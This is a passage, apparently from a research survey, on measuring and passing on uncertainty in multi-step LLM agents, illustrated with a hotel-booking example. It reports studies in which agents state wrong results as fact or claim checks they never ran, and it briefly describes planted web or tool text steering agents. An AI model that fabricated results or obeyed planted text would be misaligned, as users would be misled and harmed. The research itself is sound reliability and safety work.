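Two clicks by EvoCUA-8B in the statistics program Stata illustrate this. In the correct click, the hundreds digit of the coordinate had low entropy (0.19), but the units digit was close to a random pick among ten (2.29, where the maximum is 2.30). In the wrong click, entropy was high for the hundreds digit (2.06) and low for the units digit (0.27). A plain average of the digits' entropies is higher for the correct click (1.41) than for the wrong one (0.92). Weighting each digit by its place value reverses the order, giving 0.35 for the correct click and 1.90 for the wrong one. When asked whether its click was right, the model gave a 98% probability in both cases.

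The weighted score reached an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90 across three models on professional screens. The models' own confidence ratings, from 1 to 10, gave 0.40 to 0.46, so a wrong click was slightly more likely than a correct one to get the higher rating. SafeGround's method, which measures how widely repeated samples of a click scatter, gave 0.67 to 0.81 with ten samples per click.

Stated confidence is useful in some settings. Kumar and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.86 on professional screens and 0.97 on consumer ones, where almost all its scores were 0 or 1. They also ranked 27 ways of estimating uncertainty for each model and set of screens. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.71 among open models but 0.08 between open and commercial models, where only eight of the methods work on both. Commercial models also don't provide the token probabilities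 that the digit method requires. Someone building a booking agent would therefore have to test the available signals on the model they plan to use.

Developers can also train a model to report doubt. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Trustworthy GUI Grounding via Self-Critiqued Reinforcement Learning*, found that both general and screen-specific models were overconfident on professional software, in their token probabilities and in their stated confidence. They trained a model to give a confidence c with every click and rewarded it by 1 − (c − C)², where the target C is highest at the centre of the correct element, lower towards its edges and zero outside. A correct click near the edge therefore earns the full reward only if the model reports low confidence, so the reported confidence helps to rank clicks but is not a probability of success.

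These studies measure where an agent clicks. Ines's agent found the right hotel and the right buttons, but at the perception stage it left "non-refundable" out of the list of hotels. Click scores would not detect this error. Token probabilities wouldn't either, because an omitted word has no token to examine. The planning stage can't distinguish the Bellecour from the other hotels in the list, or an omitted condition from one that doesn't exist.

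### Planning

The planning stage turns the user's request and any output from the other stages into intended actions. Even when these inputs are correct, the agent can misread the goal, fill a gap in the request with a guess or make a poor choice. One participant in Zhou and colleagues' first study, who had checked the agent's work only at the end, said the results were "so far off from what I originally intended". The participant thought an earlier pause would have been a chance to explain the request.

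Wang and colleagues had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs. In 24 of them, the error that led to the failure arose while an agent was choosing or revising a plan. Classified by kind, 40 of the 95 errors were wrong decisions made with adequate information. In 12 runs an agent failed to ask for clarification when it should have, and in 49 an agent departed from the task as specified (a run could have several such labels). They have no figures yet on how well human annotators would agree, and they expect that a human check would change some of the labels for kind of error.

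Researchers usually look for uncertainty in a plan by having the model produce several plans and comparing them. With factual answers, they group the samples by meaning, so that "Paris" and "the capital is Paris" count as one answer. Lin and colleagues explain that this is harder for actions, because two different database queries can return the same result, and two identical calls can return different results if the environment has changed between them. Whether two ways of browsing a website are equivalent also depends on what the user wants from the site.

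Suppose Ines's agent drafts twenty plans. Half sort the hotels by price before looking at the map, and half do the reverse. Within each half, five plans book one night and five book two. If every distinct plan counts separately, there are four equally common kinds and the entropy is two bits. Grouping the plans by what they would book leaves one bit, which comes from the number of nights. The search order doesn't affect the booking, so asking Ines about it would waste her time, but asking about the number of nights would have corrected the plan.

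Now suppose all twenty plans book two nights. The entropy of the grouped plans is zero, but Ines still hasn't said when she will arrive. Every plan assumes the same arrival date, so comparing the plans can't expose the assumption. An agent would need to check its plan against the request to find that nothing in the request supports that date.

Agent runs vary a good deal in outcome even without a fault. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) had six models work through 24 multi-step tasks with tools for travel booking, messaging, trading and similar work. When nothing was broken, two runs of the same task by the same model ended in exactly the same state only 63.3% of the time. Every recorded field had to match, so the other 36.7% could include harmless differences, such as a differently worded message, as well as real errors. A monitor that treated every difference between runs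 as a warning would raise many false alarms.

Planning systems often have the model rate its own partial plans, but Lin and colleagues report that researchers seldom check whether these ratings are calibrated. A model may also rate a plan as highly feasible even though it lacks information needed to carry the plan out. Some robot planners use a more formal signal. KnowNo, for example, scores the possible next actions and keeps those above a cut-off, which is set using past cases so that the right action is kept with a chosen probability. The robot acts if one action remains and asks for help if several do. This guarantee depends on new cases resembling the old ones. Two equally good actions could also both pass the cut-off and trigger an unnecessary question.

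The next stage of the pipeline can't distinguish a bad plan from a good one. Tools can follow the instruction "Enter 11 May as the arrival date" exactly, even if the date is wrong.

### Tool execution

To carry out the plan, the agent sends a tool a request with arguments and receives a result. Most tools have a schema, a formal description of the inputs they accept. A schema can reject a booking with no date, but not one with a valid date that is wrong. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) isolates such errors by inserting a wrong argument that the schema allows and comparing that run with a clean run of the same task.

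Error messages are the clearest sign of trouble, and agents respond to them well. In Kraishan's main experiment, the software broke one tool call partway through each faulty run. In three conditions this produced an explicit error, because the call timed out, the tool disappeared, or the software rejected an argument as if it had been renamed. In a fourth, the call appeared to work but returned a wrong value of the right type, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing. A separate model, which was not told what had happened, judged from the agent's next message whether the agent treated the result as a problem.

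Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also reported one in 26.8% of clean trials, partly because the test environments produce some genuine errors. Compared with clean trials, a wrong value raised the reporting rate by 32 percentage points, about half the increase from an explicit error. Adding a prompt instruction to check every result did not change how often agents noticed problems.

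The wrong values did not clearly reduce the share of runs that reached the expected final state. However, the fault changed only what the agent saw, not the underlying records, and it happened once, so any later call returned correct data. Only a missing tool clearly lowered recovery, to 39.9%.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests, and introduced nine kinds of fault. Some faults cleared up half the time on a retry. Others persisted, which made them a harder test, but every task had another route to the answer. Over 2,100 runs with a planned fault, the agents reached the right answer in 45.6%, reported no result in 37.1%, and stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact in 17.3%. This last share ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B.

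| What the tool did | Correct answer | No result reported | Wrong result stated as fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned partial data | 39.5% | 22.2% | 38.3% |
| Returned malformed data | 55.6% | 28.1% | 16.4% |
| Timed out | 60.0% | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Denied permission | 6.6% | 78.1% | 15.3% |

Agents that couldn't open a file almost never found the answer, but they usually admitted it. Agents given partial data produced more correct answers but also far more false ones. In one run, a truncated file contained half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of 32,000 instead of the correct 48,750. This is a silent defect, an error that produces no visible failure, because nothing about the number suggests that half the table is missing. The 38.3% may be too low, because in 84 of the 307 runs where this fault occurred, it had nothing to remove from the result.

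Kaynar and colleagues found that agents usually went wrong by accepting bad data when it first arrived and building their answers on it. They also found evidence against the idea that agents invent results out of desperation after many failed attempts. When a lasting fault was visible, agents that retried the same call three or more times stated a wrong result in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried it at most once. With partial or malformed data, agents repeated the call at most once in 554 of 609 runs, and 27.8% of those runs ended in a wrong result stated as fact.

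It is unclear whether more reasoning helps. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped the agents from reasoning in writing before they acted, the rate of wrong results stated as fact rose by 8.3 percentage points. But Kraishan found that reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models changed their plans more often, and both groups recovered about equally well. The experiments made different comparisons and measured different outcomes, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Neither included the strongest current models.

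A result can also be correct when the agent receives it but wrong by the time the agent uses it. If the Bellecour raises its price after the search, the €178 result is stale but still looks valid. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that later calls may reveal the true state in time, reveal it after the error has influenced the run, or never reveal it. A booking agent might see the new price in time on the payment page, or too late on an invoice.

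Some calls succeed but appear to have failed. If a hotel accepts a reservation but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, the agent may retry after the timeout and book a second room. Wang and colleagues cite UndoBench, a benchmark in which simple retries after a lost reply duplicated the effect in 53% of trials. In another, LIMBO, frontier models repeated an action that was still in progress or had already gone through in 56% to 74% of episodes. Giving each action a unique key, so that the service can recognise a repeat, reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%. The key has to stay the same across attempts, but an agent writes a new request each time, and a key computed from the request text may no longer match if the wording changes.

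Someone may also have planted the wrong input at any of the four stages. A web page, document or tool result can contain text written to steer the agent, which enters like any other input and may not trigger an error message. Wang and colleagues describe the risk as confusing data, which may inform a decision, with authority, which permits an action. A hotel's page can inform the agent about prices, but it shouldn't be able to authorise a payment. Because the author chooses the text for its effect, error rates measured on ordinary pages are a poor guide to how often it will work.

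### Where errors enter long runs

In the experiments with broken tools, the researchers chose where to put the fault. To find where errors arise on their own, Wang and colleagues traced each of their 95 failed runs back to the earliest error that led to the failure. Most of the runs came from two systems, Magentic-One and CaptainAgent. In Magentic-One, a coordinating agent directs others that browse, read files and write code. In CaptainAgent, a manager assembles a group of specialists for each task.

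In the runs from these two systems, the median error began 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible a median of 5.5 steps later. The median delay was 5 steps for invented facts, 6 for wrong decisions and 8.5 for misread or overlooked observations.

Humans had already labelled the step that decided each of these failures in the corpus. The AI annotator chose the same step in 40 of 88 runs, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. When it chose an earlier step, the plan or list of facts usually already contained the wrong assumption, and the agent only acted on it at the step the human had labelled. Similarly, someone reviewing Ines's run might blame the payment, although the agent had settled on €190 long before.

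Wang and colleagues also describe how errors persist and spread. Five of their distinctions are useful here, and several can apply to the same run.

| Pattern | Meaning | How it could look in the hotel booking | Failed runs (of 95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated exposure | More steps give an error more chances to occur | The agent reads twelve hotel pages and could miss a condition on any of them | 38 |
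| Contamination | The agent keeps a wrong item and uses it again | The €190 limit becomes a search filter | 74 |
| Drift | The run moves away from a stated goal, plan or policy | The agent looks for the nearest hotel and stops checking prices | 36 |
| Cascade | One error influences several later events | The wrong arrival date affects the room, the train and the expense claim | 23 |
| External impact | Consequences remain after the agent's own state is restored | The company has paid for a non-refundable room | 0 |

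Repeated exposure is the only one of the five that requires no link between errors, and it comes closest to simply multiplying step success rates. Contamination was about twice as common. In contamination, a wrong item stays in use, but its effects need not branch out as they do in a cascade. For example, if an agent reads the old price limit five times for the same search, the run is contaminated without much of a cascade.

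The evidence points mainly to planning and agents' unsupported claims as sources of error. Thirty-four errors entered while agents were carrying out operations, 24 during planning, 13 when the system took on the task, 10 while agents interpreted results, and 14 later, during checking, recovery or delivery. The first category covers everything an agent does while acting, not just tool use. In 26 of those runs, the error first affected the agents' own goals, plans or beliefs, and it first affected the connection to a tool in only 6.

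Besides the 40 wrong decisions, there were 25 fabrications, in which an agent stated a fact or reported a check without any basis, or gave a tool a placeholder as if it were a real value. Agents misread or dropped an observation in 10 runs, which is the closest match to perception errors. Faulty interfaces accounted for 7 and the outside environment for 1. Retrieval has no category of its own, so the data can't show how often a stale document was the cause.

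The mix of errors also varied between systems. Fabrications started 39% of the failures in CaptainAgent but only 7% in Magentic-One. Another 20% of CaptainAgent's failures had an error from the start, mostly because the manager had given its group of specialists a garbled or different task, which they could then carry out carefully without answering the user's question.

Some failures occurred outside all four stages. A text search of all 58 Magentic-One runs found 26 in which the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of those runs, the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. Human annotators attributed 21 of those 25 failures to an agent other than the coordinator.

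All of these counts come from failed runs, so they show how failures were distributed, not how often each stage fails. The runs had no external impact because the tasks were mostly question answering, with some programming, in closed test environments, and no run changed a system that other people use. The study therefore can't show how often an early wrong assumption leads to a payment or a sent message, actions that many products ask users to confirm.

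## How uncertainty is lost when one stage passes its result to the next

Suppose the search for Ines's travel policy had found a page that lists two hotel limits for France, €190 and €160, without indicating which is in force. The model at the retrieval stage assigns a 55% probability to €190. The planning stage needs a number to filter hotels by, so the retrieval stage passes on only "Limit: €190 a night".

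The planning stage compares the Bellecour's price of €178 with this limit and reports 99% confidence that the hotel complies. That is a reasonable answer to the question of whether €178 is less than €190. But the hotel is too expensive if the limit is €160, so the probability that its price is within policy is only

0.55 × 0.99 + 0.45 × 0 ≈ 0.54

The planning stage's input doesn't include the 45% chance of a lower limit, so that chance can't affect the stage's confidence. Better calibration wouldn't help much, because the planning stage could only lower its confidence by the same amount for clear and ambiguous pages.

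*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem. Before writing a search query, an agent may assign three candidates probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2%, or it may be almost undecided, at 36%, 34% and 30%. The entropy is 0.33 bits in the first case and 1.58 bits in the second, but the agent sends the same query in both. If the next stage estimates uncertainty from the query alone, its estimate must also be the same in both cases. It may still detect weak search results, but it is then estimating the risk afresh, without information about how close the original choice was.

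An agent that handles every stage itself can reread the ambiguous page if the page is still in its context, but a separate agent that receives only "€190" can't. An agent that retrieves the figure from its memory months later has the same problem, because memory can return information without the confidence that originally came with it, as Lin and colleagues point out.

### Measuring doubt at both ends of a hand-off

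*Lost in Communication*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, calls this loss "vanishing uncertainty" and measures it in a setup where a subagent answers a question and an orchestrator relays the answer. The researchers applied four standard uncertainty estimators to both agents, using three open-weight models (ones anyone can download) on tasks that covered facts learned in training, estimates of magnitude and tool use. The two agents' uncertainty correlated only weakly, even when the researchers held the relayed content fixed.

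Standard estimators measure a model's uncertainty about its own output. An orchestrator that only has to repeat "€190" can be confident in its output however uncertain the subagent was. A developer who monitored only the orchestrator would therefore have trouble identifying the bookings in which the subagent had guessed. The weak correlation shows only that the orchestrator's confidence is a poor guide to the subagent's uncertainty. It doesn't show that the orchestrator was overconfident on average.

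A subagent could instead put its doubt into words, such as "probably €190". In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) tested how well such wording survives. They passed a 195-word news article about library renovations through a chain of 100 relays, each a fresh call to Gemini 3.0 Flash with an instruction to share the important parts with the next agent. They ran the chain 100 times and tracked 26 details. The city's name survived every run. Hedged phrases had a half-life of one relay, though the facts they qualified often persisted.

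The article contained only two hedges, and the instruction encouraged the model to cut. But a second experiment, with ten texts about artificial sweeteners, suggests a similar loss. The texts made the same claims in tones from very tentative to absolutely certain, and Ghafouri and Ferrara rated their assertiveness from 0 to 10. After 100 relays, the spread in ratings had shrunk from 4.81 points to 0.60. Tentative texts had become more assertive and assertive ones less so, until nearly all sounded moderately confident. A reader of the final text could learn very little from its tone about how certain the original was.

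### How a false figure becomes harder to check

A later stage could still rediscover a doubt by checking the claim against its source. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, studies how this becomes harder as agents rework a claim. In its pipeline, a researcher agent extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns these into prose, and a reviewer checks that the report is consistent. Each agent receives only the text from the one before it, with no sources or confidence scores.

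Singh and Pawar inserted 346 false figures into the researcher's output for 140 questions. They changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points. They described four states that a false figure passes through. The hotel column below shows how the €190 limit could go through the same states.

| State | Financial report | Hotel booking | Escape probability at the next boundary |
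|---|---|---|---|
| Raw fact | Boeing's cost of goods sold was $71.2 billion (actually $63.1 billion) | The limit is €190 | 24.6% |
| Derived | Costs rose by 8.3% | The Bellecour is €12 under the limit | 48.3% |
| Narrative | Supply problems drove up costs | The Bellecour is close to the meeting and affordable | 89.3% |
| Invisible | The reviewer approves the analysis | Within travel policy | – |

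Someone with the current policy can quickly check "€190", but to check "within travel policy" they would first have to work out which limit the agent had used.

GPT-4o, asked to flag suspicious claims without access to the filings, caught 72.0% of the false figures in the researcher's output and 50.9% in the reviewer's. The detection rate of a program that compared the numbers with reference values fell from 91.9% to 67.1%. In the final output, 23.7% of the false figures were caught by neither method. Some of the decline in detection may reflect figures that had dropped out of the text and so could no longer be found.

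The escape probabilities in the table come from another experiment, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash played all four agents. Singh and Pawar placed a gate at each of the three hand-offs. Each gate was a program that compared the numbers with reference values, marked false ones and passed a correction to the next agent. With these gates, 16.2% of the false figures reached the final report, compared with 60.7% with no gates and 58.4% with a single gate after the last agent.

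Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. But their final check could only detect errors, because no agent came after it to correct them. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a final check would work if it could send the report back for correction.

### What the escape probabilities imply for the whole chain

Singh and Pawar multiply the three probabilities to predict how many false figures survive the gated pipeline:

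0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106

If the gates' miss rates are multiplied together, 246 of 1,000 false figures would pass the first gate, 119 the second and 106 the third. That final rate of 10.6% is well below the measured survival of 16.2%, and their other results show an even higher rate, with 23.1% of false figures passing every gate. In those results, the first gate caught 75.4% of the false figures, and all three together caught 76.9%. Of the 85 figures that passed the first gate, the other two caught only about 5. The second gate alone would have caught 44 if it had caught 51.7% of them, as the multiplication assumes.

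The product relies on the Markov assumption that a figure's chance of escaping depends only on its current state. This ignores what kind of error it is and whether an earlier gate has already missed it. Some kinds are harder to catch than others. Four language models that Singh and Pawar tested on the researcher's output flagged 71% to 98% of false percentages but only 49% to 86% of false dollar amounts. The gates also shared one matching program, so a number in a format the program couldn't match could escape one gate and then the next. Correlation between steps can help a run, but correlation between checks hurts it because a later check is then less likely to catch an error that an earlier one missed.

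The model also does not account for false figures that disappear on their own, as 39.3% did without any gates. This helps explain how 23.1% could pass all the gates while only 16.2% reached the final report.

The model also does not distinguish between catching an error and removing it. Although the first gate caught 75.4% of the false figures, 70.2% were still in the analyst's text. After the second gate, 24.6% remained in the writer's text. This suggests that the second gate helped by repeating warnings, even though it found few new errors. Singh and Pawar advise developers to invest in the first gate before the others, but these figures are a reason to keep the second. In 87 of the 266 cases that the gates caught, the next agent removed the false figure without adding the correct one.

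### Scores, alternatives and full descriptions

The retrieval stage could attach a score to its result and pass on "€190, 55% confident". This adds a few tokens and would let the planning stage treat the figure with caution, but it would leave out the other possible limit, €160. If the planning stage received both figures, it could look for a room under €160, which would comply with either limit.

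A stage can also pass on a confidence score without specifying which claim it applies to. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) calls this "structural flattening". If the planning stage passes on "Hotel Bellecour, two nights, 55%", the next stage can't determine whether 55% applies to the price limit, the dates or the choice of hotel.

Even perfectly calibrated scores can leave out information that another agent needs. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives the example of two agents checking an order. One knows which of two connector types the customer ordered, and the other knows which type arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly reports a 50% chance of a match, whatever it has seen. The agents can't work out from these probabilities whether the order matches, but they could if they shared the connector types.

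In a fuller version of the task, where the orders also specified capacity and temperature, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases. A model that received the underlying facts was right in all 60. Probabilities were enough in a different task, in which three sensors gave independent readings of one machine's state. There, Chu and Shen could calculate the exact joint probability from the separate reports after correcting for information that the agents shared. A hotel booking is more like the connector task, because whether a hotel complies depends on comparing one stage's price with another's limit.

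Scores also have to be accurate to be useful. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* reports that agents solving mazes together did better when they exchanged calibrated probabilities than when they exchanged only their chosen actions, but that the advantage could disappear when the probabilities were biased. Lin and colleagues measured overconfidence in chains of questions, which suggests that uncorrected scores will often be biased.

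Passing on everything avoids these losses, but the next stage then has more to read and may misread it. Chu and Shen gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete table of 1,024 entries in compressed form and asked about one entry. The model answered 22 of 25 questions correctly and needed eight times the reasoning allowance to get all 25 right.

Messages could be shorter when the receiving agent first requested the entry it needed. The other agent could then reply with that entry alone, and the model answered all 25 questions within a message limit of 64 tokens, a quarter of the limit for the full table. This depends on the receiving agent sending the request. A smaller model, Gemma-4-E4B, left out the request in 32 of 50 exchanges and did slightly worse than when the other agent sent as many entries as would fit.

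Shi and colleagues propose passing on part of the model's internal state along with its answer. They had a small model, Qwen-1.5B, answer questions with a web search tool, and sampled 20 answers to each question to see how much they varied. A predictor given the internal state predicted which questions had produced varied answers better than one given the answer alone, a score or a written description of the doubt. The method requires access to the model's internals and a receiver that can use them, and people can't read what it passes on. Some methods for estimating the reliability of a whole run build on this idea, including the one in *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

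### What reaches the user

Ines sees only the last stage's summary, that the booking is "within travel policy". If the agent added "99% confident", the number would describe the comparison between €178 and €190. The wording would be no better a guide if Ghafouri and Ferrara's relay results apply here. When they had the model rewrite the final message for a human reader, the average number of surviving details barely changed, from 8.7 to 8.8 of the original 26.

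Asking the agent whether it is sure may not help either. An agent that has only the figure €190 can repeat the comparison and get the same answer. Ines would learn more by asking which limit it used and where that limit came from, because the agent would have to return to the page with two figures to answer.

The agent could also tell her without being asked, but prices may not be available at the retrieval stage to show which doubts will matter. The ambiguity makes no difference for a hotel at €150, but it determines whether booking the Bellecour is allowed. The retrieval stage would therefore need to pass on both limits. The planning stage could drop the lower one from the summary if it chose a room under €160, but for the Bellecour it would need to add a line such as "limit unclear: €190 or €160".

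## Methods that estimate the reliability of a whole run

A reliability estimate for Ines's whole booking has to include the doubt about the price limit, even though the last step only compares two numbers. Several recent methods try to produce such an estimate. Most measure the agent's uncertainty at each step and combine the measurements. They differ mainly in how much weight they give each step.

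### Signals at a single step

The signals available at a single step are the same ones researchers use for clicks and plans: token probabilities, disagreement among repeated samples, and the model's stated confidence. The usual score from token probabilities is the average of their negative logarithms, which is high when the model assigned its output a low probability.

*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Park et al., 2026) compares the drawbacks of three ways to estimate uncertainty. Token probabilities require no extra computation, but most leading models don't consistently provide them. Sampling works with any model but takes a lot of computation over a long run. Stated confidence takes little computation and is always available, but it has little theory behind it, and a long, noisy history can inflate it.

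They also averaged two token-based scores and the models' stated confidence over each run on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. For GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5, these averages separated failed runs from successful ones with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.69, in many cases little better than chance.

### Weighting the steps of one run

An average can hide a single very doubtful step. If four steps have uncertainties of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1, the average is only 0.3. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, use a root mean square instead, which gives large values more influence, and they multiply each step's uncertainty by a weight:

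U = √( (1/N) · Σ (Wᵢ · Uᵢ)² )

N is the number of steps, Uᵢ is the uncertainty of step i, usually calculated from token probabilities, and Wᵢ is that step's "situational weight". With all weights at 1, the four steps give 0.46. Doubling the third step's weight raises the result to 0.90.

In the simplest version of SAUP, each step's weight is the sum of two distances, both calculated by a small language model. The first measures how far the run has drifted from the question, and the second measures how poorly the latest observation fits the action that produced it. A more elaborate version uses these distances to infer whether the agent is on track, moderately off track or far off track, and it requires example runs in which people have labelled each step. Both versions produce a score for ranking runs that has no direct meaning as a probability. SAUP adds little computation to a run because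 it needs no extra samples.

Zhao and colleagues tested three models on three sets of questions that required searches. The version with learned weights had a higher AUROC than every single-step baseline in all nine settings, by 0.01 to 0.19. *Uncertainty Propagation on LLM Agent* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), the conference version, describes the improvement as up to 20%. Learning the weights from labelled examples contributed little of this, beating the plain distances by an average of only about 0.01. For GPT-4o on one question set, an unweighted root mean square did slightly better than either.

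SAUP treats a run as a line of steps. In Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Sequence to Structure*, the RUPA method links each step to the earlier ones it seems to depend on. A link can mean, for example, that the agent is repeating an action, extending earlier reasoning, trying an alternative or responding to an error. RUPA finds the links by comparing texts and looking for cue words such as "therefore", "instead" and "timeout". The score of step t is then

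Rₜ = Uₜ + 0.7 · Gₜ + 0.3 · mₜ

Uₜ is the step's own uncertainty, Gₜ is a weighted average of the scores of the linked steps, and mₜ is an average of all earlier scores in which older ones count less. The link strength is 0.95 for a repeated action, 0.85 for a response to an error, and 0.35 if the linked step is only the previous one. It falls by a fifth with each further step back. RUPA also adjusts each type of link by a factor estimated from unlabelled runs, and adds to the score if the step has drifted from the original request.

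Suppose an agent relies on a search that failed three steps ago and has an uncertainty score of 0.9, while the step just before the current one has a score of 0.1. Without the two adjustments, the search has a weight of 0.85 × 0.8² = 0.54 and the previous step has a weight of 0.35, so Gₜ is 0.59. If the weights depended only on age, Gₜ would be 0.41. By default, direct links go back at most five steps, so uncertainty from earlier steps affects the current one only through the steps in between or through mₜ.

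RUPA needs token probabilities and a small model to compare texts, but no extra runs. Replacing its links with random ones lowered AUROC for the model MiniMax-M2.7 from 0.718 to 0.681, about as much as removing the links. The gain therefore seems to come from linking the right steps. But links can only pass on uncertainty measured at some step, so RUPA would pass on almost none from the outdated €190 limit to Ines's payment.

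### Sampling other runs

*UProp* (Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2025) divides the uncertainty of a decision into two parts. Intrinsic uncertainty remains once the earlier decisions are fixed. Extrinsic uncertainty is inherited from them, and reflects how differently the agent might have decided if it had made other choices earlier. Formally, it is the mutual information between the decision and the earlier ones, which is the amount by which knowing the earlier decisions reduces uncertainty about the later one.

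In the example of the policy page that lists both €190 and €160, suppose the agent adopts the €190 limit in 55% of runs and the €160 limit in the other 45%. With the €190 limit, it books the Bellecour 90% of the time and a cheaper hotel otherwise. With the €160 limit, it always books the cheaper hotel. Over all runs, it books the Bellecour 49.5% of the time (0.55 × 0.90).

| Limit adopted | Share of runs | Intrinsic uncertainty | Inherited uncertainty |
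|---|---|---|---|
| €190 | 55% | 0.47 bits | 0.54 bits |
| €160 | 45% | 0 bits | 0.99 bits |
| Average | | 0.26 bits | 0.74 bits |

The inherited part for a single run is its pointwise mutual information, which compares the probability of each hotel under the adopted limit with its probability over all runs. For €190 it is

0.9 · log₂(0.9 / 0.495) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1 / 0.505) ≈ 0.54

Over all runs, the choice of hotel is split almost evenly, and about three quarters of the uncertainty comes from the choice of limit. An estimate based only on the hotel choice in a run with the €160 limit would show no uncertainty.

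Calculating the probability of each hotel over all runs would mean trying every possible earlier decision, so UProp carries out 10 runs by default and samples 10 possible decisions at each step. It estimates the inherited part by measuring how much the alternatives at an earlier step differ in wording from the decision the agent took. It then adds up both parts over the steps, corrects for the length of the run and averages over the runs. Like SAUP and RUPA, it produces a score rather than a probability.

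Duan and colleagues prove that UProp's estimate of inherited uncertainty converges if similar earlier decisions lead to similar later ones. But the probability of the later decision cancels out of their formula, so the estimate depends only on how varied the earlier alternatives were. If an agent might either sort hotels by price or open the map, UProp would therefore add inherited uncertainty even if both actions led to the same room.

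A six-step run needs about 600 sampled decisions. The ten runs also need an environment to act in. A booking agent can't make ten real reservations to estimate how confident it should be in one, so it would have to stop each run before payment or work in a simulated copy of the site.

UProp's AUROC averaged 0.771 over five models on the operating-system tasks of AgentBench, compared with 0.748 for the best baseline, which used the same samples. On StrategyQA, whose yes/no questions take several steps to answer, the averages were 0.628 and 0.593. Leaving out inherited uncertainty lowered AUROC on the AgentBench tasks by 4 to 7 percentage points.

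Like voting among samples, UProp can't detect a mistake that every run makes. If all ten runs read last year's policy, the uncertainty inherited from the limit would be close to zero.

### Revising a belief during the run

SAUP, RUPA and UProp measure doubt but don't change the agent's decisions. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that acts on the doubt while the agent is working. With every action, the agent states its confidence and the reason for any doubt, and both stay in its memory so that it can read them at later steps. At the retrieval stage, Ines's agent might record "€190, 55% confidence, the page also lists €160".

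If confidence falls below a threshold, usually between 0.8 and 1, the agent reconsiders the action three times in parallel, using its own stated reason as a guide. Each proposed action's score is the sum of the agent's confidences in the attempts where it chose that action, divided by three. For example, if the agent chooses a cheaper hotel in two attempts, with confidences of 0.8 and 0.7, and the Bellecour in the third, with 0.95, the cheaper hotel wins by 0.50 to 0.32. If the highest score is still below the threshold, the agent loads its full history and tries again.

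The method requires no training and no access to the model's internals. Zhang and colleagues calculated run confidence as the last, lowest or average of the stated confidence values. For an ordinary agent on the simulated household tasks of ALFWorld, the expected calibration error was between 0.26 and 0.31, depending on the calculation. With memory and reconsideration, it was between 0.09 and 0.17. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the error fell from about 0.33 to about 0.20. Keeping the doubts in memory without reconsideration produced much of the improvement. The method still depends on the agent expressing doubt at the right moment.

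LProp, the method by Shi and colleagues that passes on part of a model's internal state, keeps several candidate answers and revises their probabilities when evidence arrives. The new probability of candidate i is proportional to

[(1 − α) · bᵢ + α · pᵢ] · exp(ρᵢ)

Here bᵢ is the inherited probability, pᵢ is the probability based on the new evidence, α is the weight given to the new evidence, and ρᵢ is a learned correction that depends on the internal state. Suppose the planning stage inherits a probability of 0.45 for €160, then finds a dated page that supports €160 with a probability of 0.9. With α at 0.5 and no correction, the probability of €160 rises to 0.675. The uncertainty of the final answer is one minus the probability of the leading candidate.

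In an example that Shi and colleagues selected afterwards to illustrate LProp, a model answering a statistics question initially gave the wrong option, D, a probability of 0.92 and the right one, B, only 0.05. The probability of B rose to 0.77 after a written derivation and to 0.87 after a check of that derivation. On 1,000 yes/no questions, LProp corrected 182 of 291 wrong answers and changed 51 right answers to wrong ones. On open-ended questions, it corrected only 21 of 267 wrong answers, partly because it can't recover an answer that was missing from the original candidates.

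LProp used between 578 and 11,223 tokens per question, on average 71% fewer than UProp and 61% fewer than the method of Zhang and colleagues. But it needs the model's hidden states and between 512 and 4,096 training questions for each setting. Shi and colleagues tested it only on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on question-answering tasks they had divided into hand-offs.

### Comparisons on the same tasks

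SAUP and UProp both report results on StrategyQA, but with different models and baselines, so the published figures don't show which is better. Ma and colleagues tested several methods on the same runs from τ²-bench, Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) and GAIA (research questions). They included Tracer, which gives the most influence to the riskiest parts of a run. The table gives AUROC averaged over the three benchmarks.

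| Model | Token entropy | SAUP | Tracer | UProp | RUPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.559 | 0.595 | 0.608 | 0.588 | 0.656 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.579 | 0.608 | 0.629 | 0.595 | 0.645 |
| Gemma4-26B | 0.711 | 0.761 | 0.743 | 0.721 | 0.780 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.806 | 0.842 | 0.823 | 0.836 | 0.861 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.492 | 0.520 | 0.525 | 0.567 | 0.577 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.666 | 0.670 | 0.694 | 0.669 | 0.718 |

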